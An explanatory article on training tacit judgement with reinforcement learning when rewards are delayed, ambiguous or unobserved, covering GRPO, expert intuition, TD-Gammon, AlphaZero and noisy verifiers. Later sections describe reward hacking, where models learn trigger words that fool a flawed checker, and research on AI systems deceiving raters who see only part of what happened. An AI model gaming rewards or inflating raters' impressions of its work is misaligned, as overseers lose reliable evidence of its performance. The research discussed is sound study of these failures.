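# Training tacit judgement with reinforcement learning when no clear reward signal exists

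## What tacit judgement is and how a reward can be missing

Tacit judgement is the ability to choose well before the result is known, using criteria that the person choosing cannot fully state. Scientists, editors and doctors depend on it, and people who train language models often call it taste when it concerns what is worth doing or making. Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It works best when the score is quick and indisputable, such as whether a program passes its tests. Tacit judgement usually lacks such a score, and it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning can teach it. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

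Suppose a reviewer at a research funder has two proposals and money for one. One team wants to build a large dataset for a well-known problem. The other wants to investigate an odd result that two laboratories have reported and nobody has explained. Both teams are competent and their budgets are reasonable. She picks the second proposal. When a colleague asks why, she can name a few things she liked, but she knows she has turned down other proposals with the same features. The funder may find out in three years whether the project succeeded, or may never find out.

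### Skills without rules and results without scores

The philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". Face recognition is the usual example. People pick out a friend in a crowd at once but cannot describe the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth that let them do it. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an introduction to his thought, recounts that he also counted the hunches and informed guesses of exploratory research as tacit knowledge. The reviewer's preference for the odd result is a hunch of this sort.

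In 2014 the economist David Autor coined the phrase "Polanyi's paradox" for the observation that people perform many tasks whose rules they cannot state. He was interested in what this meant for jobs. A programmer automating a task in the ordinary way has to spell out every step, so tasks that people understand only tacitly should be hard to automate.

Being unable to write a skill down as rules is different from being unable to score its results, but the word "tacit" makes the two easy to confuse. Unlike an ordinary program, a system that learns from scores doesn't need anyone to state the rules. For example, nobody can state the rules for recognising a face, but anyone with a set of named photographs can check a guess instantly, and a system can learn from a great many such checks. A rule can also be easy to state when its results are hard to score. The AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry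 of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes five words to state but would take years to test for the general population.

So reinforcement learning can work without explicit rules, but a missing score is an obstacle. The reviewer's choice lacks both, and the missing rules make the score harder to replace. The obvious remedy is to write down what a good proposal looks like and grade against that, but she can write down at most part of it.

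### How a system learns from a score

The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action, so the policy is the model's probability of giving each response to each prompt. The reward is a number attached to a response. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward of the responses it would give to the training prompts. The model learns only from its own scored responses, so it has to find a correct response by trying, without being shown one.

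Many methods also use a value function, which estimates, partway through a task, the reward still to come. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, defines the value of a state as the expected return from that state onward. One of its examples is a robot that is rewarded for each can it collects. Searching for cans brings in more than waiting does, but it drains the battery, and a robot that runs flat needs rescuing. If two robots have collected the same number of cans, their rewards so far are equal, but the one with a full battery is in a more valuable state than the one whose battery is nearly empty. The value function is the part of reinforcement learning that most resembles tacit judgement, because the reviewer also estimates how something will turn out before the outcome is known. However, a system has to receive rewards to learn its value function.

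Much of the recent work on language models uses a method that does without a value function. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older method that they started from, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a value function alongside the policy. That function is typically a second model of about the same size, which is expensive, and it is hard to make accurate at every word when the only reward comes at the end of the response. GRPO replaces it with a simple comparison. The model answers the same prompt several times, something scores each answer, and each answer's advantage is

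Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408, and let the model answer it four times.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.25) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 428 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 406 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

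The standard deviation here is 0.433. Some implementations divide by three instead of four when computing it, which gives 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Training then makes the response with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. In the basic version, every word of a response receives the same advantage, including any false start the model later corrected. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

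If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When correct answers are rare, each one gets a larger advantage. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question, and a single correct answer among 64 would have an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

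The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. Shao and colleagues used scores from a second model that they had trained to rate solutions, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The same calculation could be run on scores from a panel of reviewers or on random numbers, but what the model learns would depend on those scores.

### Why mathematics and code came first

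A verifiable reward is one that a reliable check can compute. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the model's output is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code and compare the results with the expected ones.

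Mathematics and code already had checks that a machine could run. Wei attributes this to work done in advance. Checking a stranger's code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written tests with good coverage, a machine can check any number of attempts. An answer key does the same for competition problems. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

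Wei's evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four of these properties. This support is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular. The record therefore contains few attempts at the tasks that would really test the law. The law also describes only how easy a task is to train on, so it leaves open whether training on a hard-to-verify task is impossible or just slow and expensive.

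The two proposals do badly on almost every criterion. Reviewers disagree about which is better, each check takes three years and uses up a research budget, and a good idea can fail because a key student left.

### Four ways a reward can be missing

People often call all such tasks "hard to verify". *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post, compares this to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. For training tacit judgement, four broader kinds are enough: the reward can be delayed, ambiguous, unmeasured, or visible only for the option chosen.

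Delay is the easiest problem to describe. The diet's effect on health and the fate of the funded project will eventually be known, but little learning can happen during the wait. Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, so a single pass over the questions would produce about nine million scored answers. A funder that decides a few hundred proposals a year gets a few hundred scores a year, each for a decision made three years earlier, when the field looked different. Waiting also makes it harder to tell which decision deserves the credit, since many others will have been made in between. Still, the reward does eventually arrive. A commenter on the LessWrong post expects tasks that are merely expensive to verify to be automated much sooner than the rest, and something similar may hold for tasks that are merely slow.

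With an ambiguous reward, waiting does not help, because competent judges disagree about the same finished work. *Tournament Style RL*, a 2026 conference paper on training without a checkable answer, gives stories, jokes and supportive advice as examples, and starts from the premise that scores for such things tend to be noisy and unreliable. Scores can vary for two reasons. One judge may give the same joke a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, and averaging more ratings corrects for that. But two judges may also find different things funny, and the joke with the highest average score may be one that neither of them likes much. The funded project can have the same problem. If it ends by showing that the odd result was an artefact of the equipment, some of the panel will call it a success and others a waste.

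GRPO does not reduce this problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes their scale. Four answers scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four answers scored 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 get the same advantages. A difference of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge's scoring, therefore changes the model as much as a difference of 0.4 that everyone would see.

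A reward is unmeasured when people could agree on what counts as a good result but nobody finds out whether it happened, usually because checking takes too much time or money. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, so most essays go unchecked even though the facts are available. The funder may agree that training a good young scientist is a worthwhile result of a project, yet keep no record of what became of its students. Unlike disagreement about what counts as good, this problem can be fixed with more money. It is probably also the most common of the four ways a reward can be missing. anruigu (2026), who has worked on the later stages of language-model training, writes in an informal note that truly non-verifiable problems are rare. Most are only hard to verify, according to the note, because the available stand-ins are subjective or noisy or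 because the reward is spread over a long time. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a count of cases, but it suggests asking how much time and money a measurement would take before declaring that none is possible.

The remaining difficulty is that the funder sees only the outcome of the project it chose. It knows how the odd-result project went, but not how the dataset would have gone, since nobody built it. A bank has the same problem with the applicants it turns away, whereas an investor can look up the price of a share she did not buy. The missing outcome is a serious problem for a method that works by comparison. Suppose a model in training is given the two proposals four times and picks the odd result three times and the dataset once. The odd-result project ran and succeeded, so three answers get a reward of 1, but the fourth has no reward. If the trainer leaves the fourth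 out, the remaining rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the trainer enters a zero, the fourth answer gets an advantage of −1.73, and the model learns that the dataset was the wrong choice, though nobody knows whether it was. Entering zeros over many decisions would teach the model to agree with past reviewers whenever their choices turned out tolerably well. A trainer can instead compare funded projects with one another across many decisions. That gives real information, but only about projects that some reviewer already liked, so the model gets no evidence about the proposals that every reviewer rejected.

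When there is no clear reward, researchers use substitutes. They train a reward model on people's comparisons, write rubrics (lists of criteria) for another model to grade against, or have the model learn from examples of good work. Some wait for delayed outcomes, or use past cases whose outcomes are already known, and try to trace those outcomes back to the decisions that produced them. Others use the judgement that a language model already has from earlier training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, classifies this as "self-reward", alongside rewards from models and rewards from rules.

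## How people and game-playing programs acquire intuition

Nurses, firefighters and chess masters acquire tacit judgement from experience, and programs that play board games have acquired something very similar from reinforcement learning. But stock-pickers and political forecasters can spend decades at their work without becoming more accurate. Comparing these cases suggests what a learner needs and how much of it a research funder could supply.

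### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting companies and admired their judgement, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. The two psychologists expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that things a person can notice are reliably connected with what happens next, which they call high validity. The person also needs enough practice to learn those connections, with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

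Kahneman and Klein take intuition to be a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings the answer to mind from memory. The person need not know what the cue is, but there has to be one. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, and at first they could not say how. Researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular incidents. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Fire commanders had a similar skill. They usually thought of only one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they saw a problem with it.

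Both jobs meet the two conditions. Infections and burning buildings give early signs of what will happen, and the nurse or commander soon finds out whether it did. Predicting the price of a single stock fails the first condition, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail it too. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasters, who did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and attribute this to the complexity of history rather than to the experts. A fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fails only the second condition, because it is as regular as any other fire but hardly anyone has had practice with one.

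Validity can be high even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets still win more often over time, so there is something to learn. Expertise can also vary between tasks within a profession. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a grant reviewer might be good at judging whether a team can carry out its experiment but poor at judging whether anyone will care about the result. The feedback she gets on the second question is slow and ambiguous, and it's unclear how well a proposal's features predict its eventual importance.

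Experts can't reliably judge the accuracy of their intuitions by how sure they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Anyone collecting expert judgements to train a model should therefore be wary of selecting the most confident experts.

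A formula can sometimes succeed where practice has not made people skilled, though, which offers some encouragement for machine learning. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians' judgements and mechanical predictions, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the mechanical method's advantage to its consistency, because people give different answers to the same case on different days and a formula does not.

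In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' correct categories had been established independently. For each clinician, he then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scales to that clinician's judgements, not to the correct diagnoses. On new cases, these models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Imitation removed the clinicians' inconsistency, but the models would have copied any error that a clinician made every time.

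### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Plentiful feedback can still mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate, plentiful and linked to the right actions, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York hospital where a physician was known for diagnosing typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease, so more practice would only have made him more confident in his method.

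*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes kind from wicked environments by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person must later judge. The two sets of cases match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, and differ systematically in a wicked one. One of the paper's examples is a personnel manager who learns how well a test predicts job performance only from applicants who scored high enough to be hired. Collecting more data of the same sort may not help, because the firm never observes the low scorers at work, however many people it hires.

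The funder is in the manager's position. Einhorn and Hogarth had examined such situations in 1978, in *Confidence in Judgment*, to explain how people remain confident in judgement that is poor. Suppose 100 proposals arrive, of which 60 would succeed if funded, and the funder has money for 50. Suppose also that the funder has no judgement whatever and picks at random. On average the results will be these:

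| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Rejected | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The funder sees only the top row. Thirty successes out of 50 looks like a respectable record for risky research, and the reviewers may well credit their own judgement. The rejected proposals in the bottom row were just as good, but the reviewers can't see this because those projects never ran.

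The success rate that the funder sees also depends on things unrelated to judgement. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their earlier model and name three: the base rate of success, the proportion of cases accepted, and the effect of acceptance itself. If 90 of the 100 proposals would succeed, the random funder sees 45 successes out of 50. Even the worst possible funder, who picked all ten bad proposals, would see 40.

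Funding also changes the outcome it is supposed to test. In the earlier case where 60 projects would succeed, money and close supervision might rescue half of the funded projects that would otherwise fail. The random funder would then see 40 successes out of 50, or 80%. A funder with perfect judgement, no supervision and enough money for 80 projects would fund all 60 good projects and 20 bad ones, for a success rate of 75%. Comparing only these success rates would make the random funder appear to have better judgement.

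Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip well, and he takes this as confirmation. To test his belief, he would have to give poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. That could cost him tips, so he may reasonably choose not to test it.

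A funder could run the same experiment by setting aside ten of its 50 grants for randomly chosen rejected proposals. If the reviewers have no skill, about six of the ten should succeed, the same proportion as among their own choices. But with only ten projects, anything from four to eight successes would be unsurprising, so the funder would have to repeat the experiment several times to learn much. Each round would take three years and, if the reviewers do have skill, would waste some money on worse projects.

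### Learning from a result many moves away

In a board game, a player makes dozens of moves before anyone wins, and the rules don't score the moves along the way. Given Kahneman and Klein's requirement of rapid feedback, this makes board games look difficult too. But the final result is clear, and reinforcement learning has a method for using it.

The method is temporal-difference learning. It trains a value function, the estimate of future reward described earlier, by comparing successive estimates. In the notation of Sutton and Barto's textbook, the update is

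V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

where V(sₜ) is the estimated value of the present position, rₜ₊₁ is the reward received on the way to the next position, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the estimated value of that next position. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In a game one can set γ to 1 and give no reward until the end, when a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. V is then an estimate of the chance of winning. After every move, the estimate for the old position shifts a little towards the estimate for the new one. The estimate for the last position shifts towards the actual result.

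Suppose a player wins three games in a row, and each game passes through the same three late positions, A, B and C. The estimate for each position starts at 0.5, and α is 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first game | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| After one win | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5500 |
| After two wins | 0.5000 | 0.5050 | 0.5950 |
| After three wins | 0.5005 | 0.5140 | 0.6355 |

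The first win changes only the estimate for C. In the second game, B's estimate rises too, because B leads to C, which now looks better than even. A's estimate rises in the third game. Losses from these positions would lower the estimates. Over many games, each estimate settles around the proportion of games won from that position. The learner then has useful feedback on every move before the game ends, because it can see whether its prospects have improved.

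Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied this to backgammon in the early 1990s, in a program called TD-Gammon. Backgammon has too many positions to keep a table of estimates, so he used a neural network that estimated the chances of each outcome from a description of the board. A correction to one position then also changed the estimates for similar positions. For each roll of the dice, the program chose the legal move that led to the position with the best estimate. It played both sides, and the early games were long and aimless because the network's estimates were random at first. Tesauro's version of the update also passed part of each correction straight back to earlier positions, which made learning faster than in the table above.

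The first version of TD-Gammon was given the rules but no strategic advice. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played roughly as well as the best earlier backgammon programs, including one that Tesauro had trained on experts' moves. Later versions added board features designed with expert knowledge and looked a few moves ahead, and they approached the level of the world's best players. They played some opening rolls in unconventional ways, which leading players adopted after analysing the alternatives. Kit Woolsey, one of those players, thought the program's positional judgement was far better than his own and claimed an advantage only in small technical areas. Positional judgement is the tacit part of backgammon, the sense of which side is better placed when nobody can calculate the rest of the game. The dice make any single result a poor guide to the quality of the play, but backgammon,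 like poker, has consistent patterns, and several hundred thousand games were enough to average out the luck.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) also learned Go from self-play, but trained its value estimates more simply. Its single neural network had two outputs, a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicted the winner. After each game, training moved the value of every position towards the final result, z, by reducing the squared error (z − v)², where v was the network's prediction. It did not compare successive estimates. A brilliant move in a lost game counted as part of a loss, so the label on any one position could easily be wrong. Across millions of games these errors largely cancelled out, because players win more often from good positions.

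The program chose each move with a search that explored likely continuations and used the network's value output to judge the positions it reached, instead of playing each one out to the end. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so training also shifted the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices. The network's first guesses therefore came to include some of what the program had earlier worked out by calculation. After three days of training and about 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

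### Teaching AlphaZero's judgement to grandmasters

A program could in principle play well through calculation alone. AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess by playing against itself, also searches ahead, so its results do not show how much its network has learned. It also does not explain its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

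They took a "concept" to be a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers that it computes for each position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a direction v, using as few of the numbers as possible, such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and zₜ⁻ its activity in a rejected one. A direction that satisfies this may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things that it was trying to avoid. To concentrate on difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

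Most directions found like this were useless or already familiar, so each had to pass two tests. For the first, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the second, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 or 18 of every thousand original candidates.

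The students learned the surviving concepts quickly. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 passes by self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the choice of examples mattered. Teaching this kind of judgement through well-chosen examples appears to take far less training than acquiring it from wins and losses, at least when the student is a network of the same design as the teacher.

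Four top grandmasters then went through a similar process. They tried to find the best move in positions illustrating a concept, studied the moves AlphaZero chose, and were tested again. All four found AlphaZero's move more often after the lesson than before. In one position, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank, starting a plan to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

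This is modest evidence, since only four players took part. Schut and colleagues compared each grandmaster with his own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to that kind of puzzle. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than games won, though AlphaZero is strong enough to make this a reasonable measure. Still, the result makes it hard to explain AlphaZero's play as calculation alone, because the grandmasters picked up some of its knowledge even though they could not match its search.

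Four chess players learned new concepts from a network without anyone putting the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues did not need a vocabulary for them because they relied on the players' ability to generalise from examples. With the neonatal nurses, by contrast, researchers had turned tacit knowledge into a list of signs that other nurses could study.

### What games supply and proposals do not

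These programs show that reinforcement learning can produce tacit judgement when the result comes many decisions after the move that mattered, but not that it can do so when the result comes years later. A computer can finish a backgammon game of dozens of moves in moments, so TD-Gammon could play the 300,000 games it needed to catch up with earlier programs. A funder that made 300 decisions a year would need a thousand years to see as many results, and research would change during that time, whereas the rules of backgammon are fixed.

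The result of a game is also certain. A position may be hard to judge, but the winner is never in dispute, and the rules that decide the winner are easy to apply. No such rule settles whether a disputed research project succeeded. The update needs a score to start from, which it can then carry back through as many steps as necessary.

A game-playing program can also learn about moves it did not choose. AlphaGo Zero's search examined many alternatives before every move, and similar positions recurred in self-play, so the program could try a move in one game that it had passed over in another. It tried moves that looked bad less often, but no group of moves went permanently untested, as the rejected half of the funder's table did. A good simulator of research projects would let the funder learn about rejected projects too, and practise without limit. To build one, though, somebody would first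 have to know how the dataset and the odd result were likely to turn out, which is the judgement the simulator was meant to teach.

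## How the reward limits what is learned

Winning is a backgammon player's whole goal, but the substitute rewards people use in other tasks measure the goal only partly. What a model learns from a substitute reward depends on how training uses it.

### Training responds only to differences

GRPO and its relatives follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises its average reward fastest. For a single prompt, the policy gradient is the average, over the answers the model gives, of

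(r − b) ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, r is that answer's reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes y more probable. Trainers usually set the constant b to the average reward, but its value doesn't affect the overall average. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the model can't make every answer more probable at once. If every answer earns the same reward, the pushes cancel out. A judge who added five points to every score would therefore change nothing.

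Now suppose that one parameter controls how strongly the model favours some feature f, such as length. Raising the parameter θ multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(θf), before rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The gradient for θ then works out as

Cov(r, f) = average of (r − mean r)(f − mean f)

This covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to receive more reward, and negative if they tend to receive less. If the reward does not vary with the feature, the covariance is zero and training does not systematically increase or decrease the feature. The formula does not depend on why the feature and the reward are related, so training reinforces a feature that merely accompanies higher reward as well as one that causes it. Each parameter of a real model affects many features, but the same principle applies.

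Suppose a model in training writes four assessments of the odd-result proposal, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade them) scores each one. The judge's score is the assessment's true quality out of ten plus one point for every hundred words. The table includes the true quality for comparison, though in practice nobody would know it.

| Assessment | True quality | Words | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge | Advantage if quality were the score |
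|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 | 9 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| B | 6 | 200 | 8 | −0.53 | 0.28 |
| C | 5 | 700 | 12 | 1.60 | −0.28 |
| D | 3 | 400 | 7 | −1.07 | −1.39 |

Training makes only assessment C more probable, although C is worse than average. The best assessment, A, gets an advantage of zero, and training discourages B although it is better than average. The judge has some ability, since it correctly ranks D last. But its scores correlate at only 0.22 with quality in this group, against 0.64 with length, so the model mostly learns to write longer assessments.

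The judge in this example does not score originality. If originality is unrelated to everything the judge rewards, training will change it only by random drift. But if the judge rewards length and more original assessments tend to be shorter, training will make the model less original.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed that rewarding one feature of an answer can also reinforce other behaviour that the model produces along with it. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They then altered the checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model started writing Python-like code followed by an invented output. In one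 example, it gave −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637.

### Random errors and consistent ones

A judge can make mistakes at random or make the same mistake every time. Suppose a reviewer compares pairs of proposals, recording +1 if she prefers the first and −1 if she prefers the second, and she picks the worse one with probability p. When the first proposal is better, her average label is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Her errors shrink the signal, but each label still varies randomly by about as much as before. Averaging n labels reduces this variation by a factor of √n, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)².

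| Labels flipped | Signal remaining | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Collecting many more labels can therefore correct for random errors, as long as the labels are right more than half the time. But it doesn't reduce a consistent bias. If every reviewer on the panel favours famous laboratories, training on more of their comparisons will only reinforce that preference in the model.

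Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, work out the case where a checker makes the two kinds of mistake at different rates. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁. If R* is the reward an answer deserves, 1 or 0, the average reward it receives is

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R* + ρ₀

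The ρ₀ at the end is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on average. The remaining term is the true signal multiplied by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, or by 1 − 2p when both rates equal p.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The "backward" correction replaces the observed reward R with (R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). If 10% of wrong answers are accepted (ρ₀ = 0.1) and 20% of correct ones are rejected (ρ₁ = 0.2), an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong answers 0, but dividing by a small number also magnifies random variation. The "forward" correction avoids the division by weighting each accepted answer by ρ₁ and each rejected one by ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers average 0 and wrong answers average −0.7, so training works only by discouraging wrong answers, but on average it moves the model in the right direction.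 This correction needs an estimate of only ρ₁.

When Cai and colleagues injected errors at those rates, both corrections brought models close to the accuracy they reached with clean rewards. The gains were smaller with a real checker, which sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format. To estimate ρ₁, a small language model rechecked a sample of the rejections. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with the forward correction and 41.1% with the checker's uncorrected rewards.

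The theory assumes that the checker's error rates do not depend on what an answer contains. Cai and colleagues tested what happens when they do by making the checker reject 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, while accepting 20% of wrong answers in both. Subtracting both error rates from 1 leaves a signal of 0.35 for the first formats and 0.75 for the others, so the formula predicts slow learning. Instead, the uncorrected model got worse, falling from 20.3% before training to 17.6%, while the corrected models reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

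This gain may not come entirely from removing noise. GRPO's comparison within the group would cancel the backward correction completely, so Cai and colleagues skip that comparison when they use corrected values in the update. The corrected runs therefore differ from the uncorrected ones in this comparison as well as in the correction. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which sets the size of each training update.

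Other experiments also show that models can tolerate a good deal of random error, but not always. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards on 40% of its training questions were reversed. With no reversals, it reached 75.85%. This loss is much smaller than the factor of 25 might suggest, perhaps because the clean run had far more data than it needed. In the same study, however, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed.

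How the errors are grouped also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested several patterns of error on programming tasks. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within two points of the run without errors, but reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The GRPO formula suggests a reason. If all four answers in a group are wrong, reversing all their rewards leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Reversing only one reward gives that wrong answer an advantage of 1.73.

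These experiments redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, so they did not test a checker that consistently makes the same mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that errors in real data are often systematic and ambiguous rather than purely random. Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in their arithmetic task. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that always rejected one common format for correct answers had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format and then improved normally.

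Wrongly accepting answers did more damage when the checker made the same mistake consistently. One altered checker accepted answers that were close to correct, and by about the fiftieth training step it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all the rewards were equal and learning stalled. For checkers that wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger word, Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. A checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse completely even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the model never learned to exploit it.

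A funder choosing a judge to train a model needs to know more than the judge's average accuracy on past proposals. A judge that is right 95% of the time but always approves proposals that mention a fashionable method could be worse than one that is right 60% of the time and errs at random, because the model can learn to mention the method every time. Given enough data, the less accurate judge could still be usable.

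### When the raters see only part of what happened

Even a careful, unbiased rater may not see everything that matters. For example, a funder usually judges a running project from its annual report, without watching the laboratory work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what training on such a rater's preferences would produce.

In one model, the rater sees a record of what a system did, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The rater then prefers whichever record suggests the better result. If G is the true value of what happened and G_obs is the value the rater expects after seeing the record, training on the rater's preferences maximises the average of G_obs, whereas the aim was to maximise the average of G.

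Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In "deceptive inflation", a policy gets better ratings than a reference policy while making the rater overestimate its results by more. In "overjustification", a policy makes the rater underestimate its results by less than the reference policy does, but achieves worse results. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next step.

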